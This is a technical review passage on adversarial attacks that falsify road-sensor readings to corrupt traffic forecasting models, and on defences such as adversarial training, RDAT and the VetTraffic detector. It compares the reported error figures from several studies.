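$$\Delta_{\text{network}} = \frac{k}{N}\,\Delta_{\text{corridor}}.$$

If a corridor has five of the network's 325 sensors, the network-wide average error rises by 1/65 as much as the average error on the corridor. Even if the model predicted a standstill there while traffic was moving at 65 mph, the network-wide average would rise by only about 1 mph.

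Zhang reports that the network-wide error barely moved but does not tabulate it. This fits the formula for the bounded attack on Graph WaveNet, which adds only 0.065 mph to the PEMS-BAY average, as calculated earlier, or about 3% if the clean average is also 1.9 mph. For the false jam, the rise of 39.2 mph adds 0.60 mph, which would bring the average to 2.5 mph, an increase of almost a third, before counting any errors at the neighbouring sensors that the attack also falsifies. An operator who tracked the average closely might notice that increase.

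The attack by Liu and colleagues raised Graph WaveNet's hour-ahead error by 4.16 mph across the network, about seven times the 0.60 mph from the false jam on the corridor. But a driver choosing whether to take the corridor would be much worse off under the false jam. Network-wide error is a suitable measure when the attacker wants general disruption, but when the attacker wants to divert traffic from a single road, researchers need to report the error on that road.

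Researchers can compare attacked forecasts with the true recordings, but an operator has only the readings the sensors report. If the forecast for a corridor is 27 mph and its falsified sensors keep reporting 27 mph, the measured error there is zero, even if traffic is moving at 68 mph. Checking accuracy road by road would not reveal the attack unless the operator had an independent source of speeds, such as cameras or vehicle data.

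## Can adversarial training restore accurate forecasts?

An operator who can't tell false sensor readings from true ones can still make the forecasting model less sensitive to them. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately falsified traffic data. In 2023 tests on the model Graph WaveNet, this recovered 93 to 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack on a fifth of the sensors. It recovered much less for two other models. The attack in these tests was short and closely resembled the one used in training.

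### Training on falsified readings

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the smallest error on true readings. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the smallest error on the worst readings an attacker could submit:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t \; \max_{S_t,\,X'} \; L\big(f_\theta(X'_{t-11}, \dots, X'_t;\, W),\; Y_t\big).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, with the usual limits $\eta$ on the number of victim sensors and $\varepsilon$ on each change. $Y_t$ is the traffic that followed. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers approximate it with an attack. One training step goes as follows:

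1. Take a batch of past traffic data, for which the following hour is already known.
2. Choose the victim sensors.
3. Run PGD against the current forecaster to falsify the victims' readings.
4. Measure the forecast error on the falsified readings and adjust $\theta$ to reduce it.

Each training step changes the forecaster, so the next step needs a new attack. Using five PGD steps per attack raises the number of backward passes per training step from one to six, and choosing which sensors to perturb with TDNS adds about six more. The developers have the true label, so they don't need a surrogate.

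A linear forecaster shows what this training changes. Suppose the forecast is a weighted sum of the readings, with weight $w_i$ on reading $i$, and its error on true readings is $r$. The attacker moves each victim's reading by $\varepsilon$ in the more harmful direction, so the worst absolute error is

$$\max_{|u_i| \le \varepsilon} \Big| r + \sum_{i \in S} w_i u_i \Big| = |r| + \varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} |w_i|.$$

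Adversarial training adds a penalty on the weights of readings from the attacked sensors, and the forecaster learns to rely on them less. Because those readings also carry real information about traffic, the forecaster will probably lose some accuracy on unperturbed data.

### The first test, in 2022

Liu and colleagues tried this defence in a 2022 study on Graph WaveNet with the PEMS-BAY dataset. During training, they attacked randomly chosen sensors in one version and the sensors that TDNS picked in another. In a third version, which they call Mixup, they trained the model on a random mixture of true and falsified examples. The table gives MAE in mph under white-box attacks on 10% of the sensors.

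| Training | No attack | Random victims | PageRank | Betweenness | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.029 | 6.148 | 6.159 | 6.172 | 6.151 |
| Adversarial, random victims | 2.116 | 2.544 | 2.554 | 2.566 | 2.539 |
| Mixup | 2.309 | 2.748 | 2.757 | 2.750 | 2.779 |
| Adversarial, TDNS victims | 2.094 | 2.470 | 2.446 | 2.455 | 2.447 |

Adversarial training removed 88 to 89% of the error added by attacks on random victims. It raised the error on true readings by 3 to 4%, while Mixup raised it by 14%. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising large weights ($L_2$ regularisation), but this failed to stop the attack. The penalty shrinks weights throughout the network, whether or not an attacker can exploit them.

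The table leaves out TDNS, the attack the paper proposes and the most damaging one in the study, at 6.47 mph without a defence. It therefore doesn't show how the defended models perform under that attack.

Training on TDNS victims gave errors 0.07 to 0.11 mph lower than training on random ones. The reported standard deviations are smaller than this difference, at below 0.04 mph, but they may come from repeated attacks on a single trained model, since the table gives no spread for the clean errors. In the 2023 tests, the attacked error of models with ordinary adversarial training had a standard deviation of about 0.15 mph over five runs, which is larger than the difference here.

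### Why attack only a few sensors, and different ones each time?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that forecasting models trained with attacks on a small share of randomly chosen sensors did better against the same strength of test attack than models trained with attacks on a large share. They had expected that attacking more sensors during training would make the models more robust. Choosing new random sensors at each training step also worked better than always attacking those with the highest degree or PageRank.

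A simple example suggests why. Ten sensors near a road predict its speed an hour later equally well, and the forecast is a weighted sum of their readings. The table shows how many mph the forecast moves when the attacker shifts readings by 40 mph.

| Weights | Sensor 1 falsified | Sensor 2 falsified | All ten falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on sensor 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| All weight on sensor 2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
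| 0.1 on each sensor | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.05 on each, and half on the road's usual speed | 2 | 2 | 20 |

If training always attacks sensor 1, the forecaster can become immune to that attack by moving all the weight to sensor 2. An attacker who then falsifies sensor 2 does as much damage as before. If training attacks one random sensor at a time, moving the weight to a single sensor no longer helps. The mean squared change in the forecast is 160 with all the weight on one sensor and 16 with equal weights, so training favours spreading the weight.

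If the attacks used in training perturb all ten sensors, how the forecaster divides the weight among them makes no difference. The only defence is to give less weight to current traffic, as in the last row. When a real jam cuts speeds by 40 mph, that forecast falls by only 20 mph.

Liu and colleagues blame overfitting instead. The training loss was unstable with 80% of the sensors under attack and steadier with 10%. But an unstable training loss doesn't show overfitting, which is when a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. The forecaster may have learned to ignore its inputs, which would explain the results at least as well.

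### How RDAT chooses its victims

Liu and colleagues based a method called reinforced dynamic adversarial training (RDAT) on these findings. It uses the policy network described earlier to pick victim sensors one by one.

The network first turns the past hour of traffic into a list of numbers for each sensor, using layers much like those of Graph WaveNet. Before each pick, it combines the average of these lists with the list for the last sensor chosen to form a query $q$. It compares the query with a key $k_j$ for every sensor $j$, and the score is

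$$r_j = C \tanh\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the key and $C$ is a constant that limits the scores. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable sensor not yet chosen becomes the next victim.

#### A reward measured against a baseline

The network learns from a reward. The obvious reward is the forecast loss that its chosen sensors cause, but that loss falls during training as the forecaster becomes more robust. RDAT therefore subtracts the loss caused by a baseline selector, which in practice is TDNS:

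$$\text{reward} = L(\text{policy's victims}) - L(\text{baseline's victims}).$$

Suppose that early in training, perturbing the sensors the policy chooses causes a loss of 10, and perturbing the baseline's causes a loss of 9. Later, the losses are 4 and 2. Judged by its loss alone, the policy would seem to be choosing much worse than before, but the reward, which is the difference between the two losses, has risen from 1 to 2. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning rule, then makes the policy more likely to choose sets of sensors with high rewards.

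To save time, RDAT calculates this reward by adding random noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to the victims' readings instead of running PGD. This shortcut can favour the wrong sensors. For example, one sensor might influence a forecast through a single reading with weight 0.6, and another through 12 readings with weight 0.1 each. Random noise typically moves the forecast by $0.35\varepsilon$ through the first sensor and $0.20\varepsilon$ through the second, where the 12 changes partly cancel out. An optimised attack moves it by $0.6\varepsilon$ through the first and $1.2\varepsilon$ through the second. The reward would favour the first sensor, although the second is twice as useful to an attacker.

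RDAT trains the policy network alongside one forecaster, then freezes the network and uses it to train the final forecaster. The frozen network takes only the traffic data as input, not the forecaster's parameters. If it always picks the sensors with the highest probability, it will pick the same ones for a given hour in every pass through the data, even after the forecaster has learned to resist attacks on them.

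#### Learning from the previous model

Changing the victims can create a new problem, which Liu and colleagues call forgetting. The forecaster adapts to the latest victims and loses some of its resistance to earlier ones. RDAT counters this with self-distillation, in which the model from the previous epoch (one full pass through the training data) acts as a teacher, $f^{T}$. The loss becomes

$$\big(f_\theta(X') - Y\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(f_\theta(X') - f^{T}(X)\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.4,$$

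averaged over all forecasts. The teacher receives the true readings $X$, while the new model receives the falsified ones, $X'$.

For one forecast, the loss is smallest at $(Y + \alpha f^{T}(X))/(1+\alpha)$. If the true speed was 60 mph and the teacher predicted 64, the new model's target is 61.1 mph, which is 29% of the way from the true speed to the teacher's forecast. This should keep the model from changing too much between epochs. However, it addresses forgetting indirectly, because the new model isn't trained again on the previous epoch's false readings.

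Liu and colleagues write that removing self-distillation reduced the standard deviation of the results by 60% on PEMS-BAY and 27% on PeMS-D4. They presumably mean adding it, since they cite these figures as evidence that self-distillation makes training more stable.

### Results on Graph WaveNet

The attack falsified 10% of the sensors during training and 20% in the tests, or 65 sensors on PEMS-BAY. Every attack was white-box, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and five steps of 0.1. Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

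They compared RDAT with five other training methods:

- Ordinary adversarial training attacks random sensors.
- AT-TDNS attacks the sensors that TDNS picks.
- Mixup, as the 2023 paper describes it, blends pairs of training examples and their labels.
- TRADES balances accuracy on true inputs against robustness.
- GraphAT is a form of adversarial training for graph data.

The table gives the MAE without an attack and under the TDNS attack, with standard deviations in brackets. The recovered share is the fraction of the error added by the attack that the defence removed. For PEMS-BAY it is $(7.82 - \text{defended error})/(7.82 - 1.78)$, and the formula for PeMS-D4 is equivalent. Any loss of clean accuracy caused by the defence lowers the share.

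| Training | PEMS-BAY, clean (mph) | PEMS-BAY, attacked (mph) | Recovered | PeMS-D4, clean (vehicles) | PeMS-D4, attacked (vehicles) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 (0.05) | 7.82 (0.74) | – | 22.4 (0.5) | 106.2 (13.6) | – |
| Adversarial, random victims | 1.89 (0.15) | 2.20 (0.15) | 93% | 23.7 (1.0) | 28.1 (1.2) | 93% |
| AT-TDNS | 1.94 (0.13) | 2.23 (0.15) | 93% | 24.7 (2.5) | 27.5 (1.5) | 94% |
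| Mixup | 1.98 (0.13) | 2.30 (0.13) | 91% | 24.4 (0.6) | 29.1 (1.0) | 92% |
| TRADES | 1.82 (0.17) | 2.94 (0.65) | 81% | 22.2 (1.1) | 37.2 (0.7) | 82% |
| GraphAT | 2.02 (0.31) | 2.32 (0.37) | 91% | 24.2 (2.6) | 29.2 (3.3) | 92% |
| RDAT | 1.80 (0.08) | 2.09 (0.07) | 95% | 24.4 (1.7) | 27.5 (1.0) | 94% |

All six methods removed most of the damage. With RDAT, the forecast error on PEMS-BAY during the attack is well below the historical average's error of 2.88 mph, so the forecasts remain useful.

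#### Is RDAT better than ordinary adversarial training?

The evidence that RDAT improves on ordinary adversarial training is weak, because chance could easily explain its leads under the TDNS attack. On PEMS-BAY, the lead is 0.10 mph, which is smaller than the ordinary method's standard deviation of 0.15 mph. With five runs of each method, that lead is about 1.4 standard errors. On PeMS-D4, the lead is 0.57 vehicles, or 0.8 standard errors, and RDAT's result is practically identical to that of AT-TDNS.

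RDAT did somewhat better on PEMS-BAY when the attacker chose sensors at random or from the road map. Its four leads there are 0.15 to 0.18 mph, each about 2.4 standard errors, but they are not independent because they presumably come from the same five trained models. Under the TDNS attack on PEMS-BAY, GraphAT had a slightly lower RMSE, at 4.38 mph compared with 4.45 for RDAT.

On PEMS-BAY, RDAT has most of its lead over ordinary adversarial training even without an attack. Its error is 0.09 mph lower on clean data, which accounts for 85% of the 0.10 mph gap under attack. An attack adds about 0.3 mph to either model's error, so RDAT seems to forecast slightly better but resist attacks about equally well.

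Liu and colleagues also tested attacks on 40 to 100% of the sensors. They report that RDAT did best at every level, with improvements of 14% on PEMS-BAY and 3% on PeMS-D4 when the attacker falsified every sensor.

#### Choosing sensors no longer helps much

Adversarial training removes most of the attacker's gain from choosing sensors well. Against an undefended Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, choosing sensors with TDNS caused 1.40 mph more error than choosing them at random. After ordinary adversarial training the difference was 0.002 mph, and after RDAT it was 0.08 mph. On PeMS-D4, the difference fell from 21.4 vehicles to 1.9 with ordinary adversarial training and 1.8 with RDAT. This fits the ten-sensor example, where training spreads the weight until no sensor is a much better target than the others.

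#### The alternatives

TRADES kept the clean error low but left roughly two to four times as much of the damage as the other methods. This is the kind of trade-off TRADES makes, but the 2023 paper does not explain how it adapted the method, which Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 cannot be directly applied to regression. The 2023 paper also calls the method "TRADE" and cites a different work on adversarial training, by Tramèr and Boneh.

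*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) proposes two defences against an attacker who falsifies a few time series to spoil the forecast for a related one. One is a min-max method like those above. The other is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the resulting forecasts. This reduces the effect of a false reading tuned to one exact input, but the noise also blurs real changes in traffic.

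### The cost when nobody attacks

Any loss of accuracy from adversarial training affects forecasts all the time, while the benefit comes only during attacks. On PEMS-BAY, RDAT raised the clean error by 0.02 mph, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Liu and colleagues report a 1.12% improvement in clean performance, but this is relative to the best of the other defended models, and the undefended model is still slightly more accurate.

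On PeMS-D4, RDAT raised the error on unattacked data from 22.4 to 24.4 vehicles, or 9%, while ordinary adversarial training raised it by 5.5%. One reason may be that the training loss uses only attacked inputs, so the forecaster never trains on an hour of entirely unaltered readings.

If $c$ is the rise in clean error and $g$ is the reduction in attacked error, the defence lowers the average error over time when attacks cover more than this share of the time:

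$$p = \frac{c}{c + g}.$$

For RDAT on PeMS-D4, $p = 2.03/(2.03 + 78.6)$, or 2.5%, which is about 36 minutes a day. On PEMS-BAY, $p$ is 0.3%, or under five minutes a day. Few operators would expect attacks on a fifth of their sensors for half an hour every day. But for an operator who cares more about avoiding a few disastrous forecasts than about the average, the defence may be worthwhile even if attacks are rare.

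### Weaker results on STGCN and ASTGCN

The defence is much less convincing for the two other forecasters that Liu and colleagues tested on PeMS-D4 data. The table gives MAE in vehicles per five minutes. For STGCN, it shows results for the attack on the highest-degree sensors, because the TDNS figure for the undefended model is the copying error mentioned earlier.

| Training | ASTGCN, clean | ASTGCN, TDNS attack | Recovered | STGCN, clean | STGCN, degree attack | Recovered |
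|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.3 (1.2) | 120.2 (14.1) | – | 27.9 (0.5) | 94.9 (6.0) | – |
| Adversarial, random victims | 34.7 (1.8) | 69.6 (3.5) | 54% | 33.3 (3.9) | 48.4 (10.5) | 69% |
| AT-TDNS | 29.6 (2.7) | 71.6 (3.8) | 52% | 31.8 (1.3) | 53.3 (1.5) | 62% |
| RDAT | 35.0 (3.9) | 71.8 (4.9) | 52% | 34.3 (5.9) | 45.4 (11.8) | 74% |

On ASTGCN, RDAT removed about half of the damage from attacks but raised the error on clean data by 28%. By the formula above, attacks would have to last more than three hours a day for RDAT to lower the average error. AT-TDNS gave almost the same protection and raised the error on clean data by only 8%.

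On STGCN, RDAT had the lowest average error under attack. But its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 vehicles, so an operator who trained a single model could get far less protection than average. GraphAT raised STGCN's error on clean data by 69%, to 47.1 vehicles.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Graph WaveNet does better because it learns the connections between sensors and can give less weight to vulnerable ones. This could explain the difference from STGCN, whose road graph is fixed, but not from ASTGCN, whose attention layers also adjust the weights between sensors. ASTGCN may do worse because its forecasts depend heavily on each sensor's own readings, as the attack results on PEMS-BAY suggested. If so, it could resist false readings only by giving up much of its best information, which would fit the large rise in clean error.

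### Extensions since 2023

*SAFER-predictor* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) divides training into two phases. The forecaster first learns normal traffic patterns from clean data, and adversarial training then fine-tunes it to handle corrupted inputs. This order might reduce the loss of accuracy on clean data, since the model has fully learned normal traffic patterns before adversarial training begins. The study focuses mainly on missing and noisy data caused by faulty sensors, storage problems and bad weather. It reports high accuracy under various kinds of perturbation and derives an upper limit on the forecast error for certain noise levels.

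Also in 2025, Bai, Ji and colleagues applied adversarial training to traffic accident forecasts in *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution*. Most places have no accident at most times, so the data consist mainly of zeros. The table gives recall, the percentage of accident cases that the forecaster identified. The attack was STPGD with TDNS, and MinGRE is the method Bai and colleagues propose.

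| Training | New York, clean | New York, attacked | Chicago, clean | Chicago, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.96 | 27.42 | 19.26 | 16.16 |
| Adversarial, random victims | 32.31 | 30.38 | 18.43 | 16.82 |
| AT-TDNS | 31.89 | 30.97 | 17.83 | 17.53 |
| MinGRE | 33.99 | 34.00 | 20.63 | 20.63 |

AT-TDNS recovered about half of the recall lost to the attack, but it lowered recall on clean data by 2.1 percentage points in New York and 1.4 in Chicago. For cases without accidents, recall on clean data fell by only 0.6 and 0.1 points, so an average over all cases would understate the loss. Bai and colleagues found that accident cases tend to have smaller gradients. A selection rule based on gradients therefore mostly picks places without accidents to attack, and the forecaster gets little adversarial training on accidents, the cases that matter most.

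MinGRE adjusts the gradients so that training attacks more of the accident cases, and it adds a loss that separates their internal representations from those of other cases. The attack then had no harmful effect, which could mean that the forecaster is robust or that the attack failed to find a useful gradient. The second explanation has some support. MinGRE uses a loss based on the negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts. On the Chicago data, a forecaster trained with such a loss but without adversarial training was also unaffected by every attack, judging by the gap in recall between accident cases and the rest. Attacks computed on a different model and transferred to MinGRE would help distinguish the two explanations.

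### How demanding were the tests?

In the 2023 tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the defended model and could perturb twice as many sensors as in training. Otherwise, the attack was the same as in training, using PGD with the same bound and five steps of 0.1.

Five steps are probably too few, since bounded attacks on undefended forecasters needed 20 to 40 steps to reach full strength in Zhang's experiments. Attacks on a defended forecaster may need even more, because training against five-step attacks can make short attacks fail without making the forecaster robust to longer ones. To rule this out, researchers would have to increase the number of steps until the damage levels off, try several random starting points, and include attacks transferred from other models.

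The tests were harsher than reality in one respect, because the attack computes new false readings for each forecast, which a live attacker can't do. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes computing them this way as general practice in attacks on forecasters. The tests don't show how a defended forecaster responds to a consistent series of false readings.

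Zhang retested RDAT on five forecasters and writes that adversarial training curbs the bounded attacks it trains on, but doesn't publish figures for those attacks. The only detailed measurements of RDAT's protection against them therefore come from the group that developed it. Zhang's figures are for false jams that imitate real congestion, and RDAT gave little protection against most of those.

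## Does the protection hold against attacks the model was not trained on?

The protection mostly does not hold. Zhang attacked RDAT-trained forecasters with a false jam, which imitates real congestion on a corridor of five connected sensors, and in most settings RDAT removed little of the damage. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, RDAT reduced the corridor's MAE under attack from 41.1 mph to 39.7 mph, recovering about 4% of the lost accuracy. RDAT recovered 95% in the 2023 tests by Liu and colleagues, but those tests used the kind of attack RDAT trains on and measured error over the whole network.

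The table gives the corridor's MAE under the false jam, in mph for PEMS-BAY and METR-LA and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4.

| Forecaster | PEMS-BAY, no defence | PEMS-BAY, RDAT | METR-LA, no defence | METR-LA, RDAT | PeMS-D4, no defence | PeMS-D4, RDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 41.1 | 39.7 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 61.5 | 77.2 |
| STGCN | 47.3 | 45.5 | 29.7 | 33.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
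| DCRNN | 56.5 | 48.7 | 41.2 | 32.9 | 102.5 | 74.7 |
| STTN | 40.2 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 36.9 | 13.6 |
| STAGGCN | 76.4 | 72.0 | 105.0 | 97.2 | 137.2 | 145.0 |

RDAT increased the error in five of the 15 settings and reduced it by less than 10% in another five. In the remaining five, it reduced the error by 14 to 27% on DCRNN, by 49% on STTN with PEMS-BAY and by 63% on STTN with PeMS-D4. Zhang calls adversarial training "nearly useless" against this attack, which is a fair description of ten settings but not of the other five. The results don't show why RDAT reduces STTN's error so much on two datasets and not at all on the third.

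### Why RDAT fails against false jams

Zhang argues that a forecaster can't learn to reject plausible fake slowdowns without also forecasting real congestion less accurately. Suppose a corridor's sensors report 30 mph. That is the true speed if the jam is real, but if it is fake, traffic is moving at 65 mph. If half of the training examples with such readings are fake and nothing else distinguishes them, the forecast with the smallest squared error is 47.5 mph, which is wrong by 17.5 mph whether the jam is real or fake.

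This argument requires that the two kinds of jam look the same to the model, but Zhang's own detector, described below, separates them almost perfectly. The argument also concerns what a forecaster could learn from false jams. RDAT never trained on any, so it may have failed only because the attack was unfamiliar.

The false jam may also be larger than the changes RDAT trained on. Liu and colleagues trained with changes of up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 40 mph. The false-jam attack has no such limit, but in one example, described below, it lowered the readings by only about 10 mph. If Zhang's version of RDAT trained on changes of up to 40 mph, size cannot explain that kind of failure.

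RDAT may not have trained on slowdowns as large as 10 mph. If the model scales speeds in standard deviations, the same bound may allow changes of only about 5 mph, half that size. Such a small limit would fit the modest damage that Zhang's bounded attack did to Graph WaveNet.

The false jam also differs from RDAT's training attacks in which sensors it falsifies. It covers the corridor and every sensor directly linked to it, so no corridor sensor has a neighbour with true readings. RDAT's training attacks falsify 10% of the sensors. If those sensors were chosen at random, the chance that a given sensor and all seven of its neighbours were false would be $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. RDAT's policy network may choose sensors in clusters, but a forecaster trained this way could still learn to check each sensor against its neighbours, which doesn't help when they are all false.

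To separate these explanations, researchers could train one forecaster on attacks with a larger bound and another on bounded attacks against connected groups of sensors, then test both on false jams with the same maximum change.

Robustness does not transfer reliably in other fields either. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training malware detectors on one type of attack gave no consistent protection against another. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found that training deepfake detectors on several attacks together helped against unseen ones, but that leaving any one attack out of training made the detectors easier to fool.

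### Training on the false jam itself

Training on false jams worked much better than RDAT. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, it reduced the corridor error from 41.1 to 14.3 mph. It lowered the error relative to the undefended model in all 15 settings, by 55 to 82% on PEMS-BAY, 41 to 76% on PeMS-D4 and 4 to 44% on METR-LA. RDAT did better in two settings, Graph WaveNet on METR-LA and STTN on PeMS-D4.

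These results also weaken the argument that false jams are impossible to reject. On PEMS-BAY, the forecasters learned to avoid more than half of the damage. This may have made their forecasts of real jams worse, but Zhang's tables don't report the defended models' errors on true readings, either overall or for congested roads.

The protection weakens when the attack covers more sensors than it did in training. There, it covered the corridor and its direct neighbours. For STGCN on PEMS-BAY, the error was 13.7 mph under that attack, 25.6 mph when it also covered sensors two links away, and 34.8 mph when it extended to three links away. The forecaster may have learned to rely on sensors just outside the area attacked in training, which the wider attack then falsified.

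Part of the increase could be because a wider attack does more damage to any forecaster, defended or not. Zhang doesn't report the undefended error for the wider attacks. These attacks would also require access to many more sensors, whereas Zhang assumes that a real attacker controls only a few.

### VetTraffic

Zhang proposes a defence called VetTraffic, which adds a detector to a forecaster already trained on false jams. The detector computes how far each reading is from the average of the sensors downstream and from the average of those upstream:

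$$r_{\text{out}} = X - P_{\text{out}}X, \qquad r_{\text{in}} = X - P_{\text{in}}X.$$

$P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the tables of weights for the two averages. The detector also measures how abruptly each sensor's speed changes over time. A small graph neural network turns all this into a suspicion score $s$ between 0 and 1 for every sensor.

Separating the two directions helps because a queue grows backwards from a bottleneck. The table shows three cases on the five-sensor road from earlier, where traffic flows from A to E. All three concern sensor C, which reads 30 mph.

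| Speeds at B, C and D (mph) | Gap from upstream sensor B | Gap from downstream sensor D |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 60 (only C is false) | −30 | −30 |
| 60, 30, 30 (the back of a real queue) | −30 | 0 |
| 30, 30, 30 (all three are false) | 0 | 0 |

A sensor that reports a lower speed than both of its neighbours is more suspicious than one that reports a lower speed than only its upstream neighbour. But inside a wide false jam, neighbouring sensors all report similar speeds, so the detector has to rely on the edges of the jam and on how the readings change over time.

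A second component, the adapter, passes the detector's output to the forecaster:

$$X_{\text{aug}} = X + \mathrm{adapter}\big([X,\ s,\ PX,\ r_{\text{out}},\ r_{\text{in}}]\big),$$

where $PX$ is the average of each sensor's neighbours. The adapter starts with an output of zero, so at first the system behaves exactly like the forecaster alone. Training then changes only the detector and the adapter, while the forecaster's parameters stay frozen. Each training step creates new false jams against the whole system. The loss combines the forecast errors on true and falsified readings with a penalty for flagging the wrong sensors.

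The adapter adds a number to each reading. Zhang contrasts this with overwriting suspicious readings, which discards the original values, but adding a large enough number has the same effect. If C reports 30 mph and its neighbours average 60, the adapter can add 30, which amounts to replacing C's reading with that average. It can also add less when the evidence is weak.

#### How much it improves the forecasts

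The table compares VetTraffic with the same forecaster without it. Units are as before.

| Forecaster | PEMS-BAY, false-jam training | PEMS-BAY, VetTraffic | METR-LA, false-jam training | METR-LA, VetTraffic | PeMS-D4, false-jam training | PeMS-D4, VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 14.3 | 11.9 | 29.3 | 26.6 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| STGCN | 13.7 | 12.6 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
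| DCRNN | 17.2 | 15.0 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| STTN | 7.1 | 5.6 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| STAGGCN | 34.2 | 27.1 | 59.3 | 50.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

VetTraffic has the lower error in 13 of the 15 settings, with a median reduction of 12% over all 15. In two of those 13 settings, the difference is only 0.3 and 0.4 vehicles. Zhang repeated the experiment with different random seeds in only three settings, where the differences had standard deviations of up to 0.4, so differences that small may be due to chance.

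Most of the protection comes from training on false jams. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, this training reduced the error by 26.8 mph, and VetTraffic reduced it by another 2.4 mph. Zhang concludes that discounting suspicious readings works better than retraining the forecaster on the attack, but VetTraffic does both.

The remaining errors are large. On METR-LA, Graph WaveNet's corridor error is 26.6 mph with VetTraffic, 30.5 mph without any defence and 4.0 mph without an attack. The best result for speed, 5.6 mph for STTN on PEMS-BAY, is almost twice the error of the historical average, which is 2.88 mph over the whole network. An operator who knew which corridor was under attack would probably do better to ignore its sensors and use the usual speed for that time of the week.

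*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends removing components one at a time to find out which ones make a defence work. Zhang did this in three settings. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, a detector without the traffic-based gaps lowered the error from 14.2 to 13.8 mph, and adding the gaps lowered it to 11.8. On PeMS-D4, the error was slightly lower without the gaps (31.2 vehicles) than with them (32.1). These upstream and downstream comparisons therefore seem useful for speeds but not for flow.

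#### Wider attacks

Zhang writes that detection generalises to unseen attacks, which adversarial training cannot do, and that VetTraffic's advantage grows as the attack widens. The table gives the errors for the three settings tested, with false-jam training first and VetTraffic second.

| Attack reaches | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | STGCN, PEMS-BAY | Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours | 14.4 / 11.7 | 13.7 / 12.6 | 36.7 / 32.0 |
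| Two links away | 16.1 / 13.2 | 25.6 / 22.3 | 38.1 / 33.1 |
| Three links away | 18.8 / 15.3 | 34.8 / 32.8 | 43.2 / 37.0 |
| Total increase | 31% / 31% | 154% / 160% | 18% / 16% |

For Graph WaveNet, the gap between the methods grows mainly because both errors grow. In percentage terms, VetTraffic's error grows about as fast as that of the forecaster without it. For STGCN, the gap widens from 1.1 to 3.3 mph and then shrinks to 2.0. VetTraffic has the lower error at every distance, but the detector doesn't stop accuracy from declining.

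#### An attacker who knows about the detector

Detectors often look effective until an attacker takes them into account. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs to classifiers. For their strongest test, they wrote a new loss function to find inputs that both fool the classifier and evade the detector.

Zhang tested VetTraffic in a similar way. All the attacks on it already use gradients through the whole system, and one version also tries to lower the suspicion score. On Graph WaveNet with PEMS-BAY, that version raised the error from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. Zhang describes the increase as small, and the error was still lower than the 14.2 mph with false-jam training alone. But VetTraffic's lead fell from 2.3 mph to 0.6, so the attack removed about three quarters of the protection the detector had added.

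Another test increased the number of attack steps from 10 to 80, and the error rose steadily from 5.1 to 23.8. Zhang takes this as evidence that the attack's gradients work properly and that the defence isn't merely hiding them. But the attack was still getting stronger, so the main results, which use 40 steps, probably understate what an attacker using more steps could do. Zhang gives no 80-step result for false-jam training to compare.

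#### False alarms in slow traffic

A detector that flags real jams would do harm by hiding congestion from drivers. When Zhang checked the slowest quarter of the true readings, VetTraffic flagged 0% of them, compared with 62 to 100% of the attacked readings. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attacked input gets a higher score than a random true one, was between 0.996 and 1.

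This is encouraging, but the slowest quarter is an easy test. It averages six hours a day per sensor, so much of it may be ordinary slow traffic. The hard cases are sudden events such as crashes, which cause sharp differences between neighbouring sensors. Zhang acknowledges that VetTraffic could wrongly flag a real event that resembles an attack.

The number of false alarms also depends on the number of readings. With 325 sensors each scored every five minutes, the slowest quarter contains 23,400 scores a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would round to 0% but still produce about 94 false alarms a day.

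### A mild slowdown on a freeway

Zhang illustrates the attack and the defences with one corridor in the PEMS-BAY data. Traffic was moving at 68.1 mph. The attacker lowered the readings on five sensors from 68.7 to 58.6 mph and adjusted those of their direct neighbours to match. The table shows the resulting forecasts and the travel time each implies for a five-mile trip. The last row is a simple comparison that assumes the reported speed will continue.

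| Method | Forecast (mph) | Error (mph) | Predicted trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 | – | 4.4 |
| No defence | 31 | 37.1 | 9.7 |
| False-jam training | 53.9 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| VetTraffic | 60.3 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Repeating the false reading | 58.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 |

VetTraffic nearly halved the error that remained after false-jam training. Its suspicion score rose from 0 to 1 on the corridor, where the readings were well below the values expected from neighbouring sensors and too smooth over time. The attack penalises abrupt changes to make the false readings look realistic, which may have helped VetTraffic detect them.

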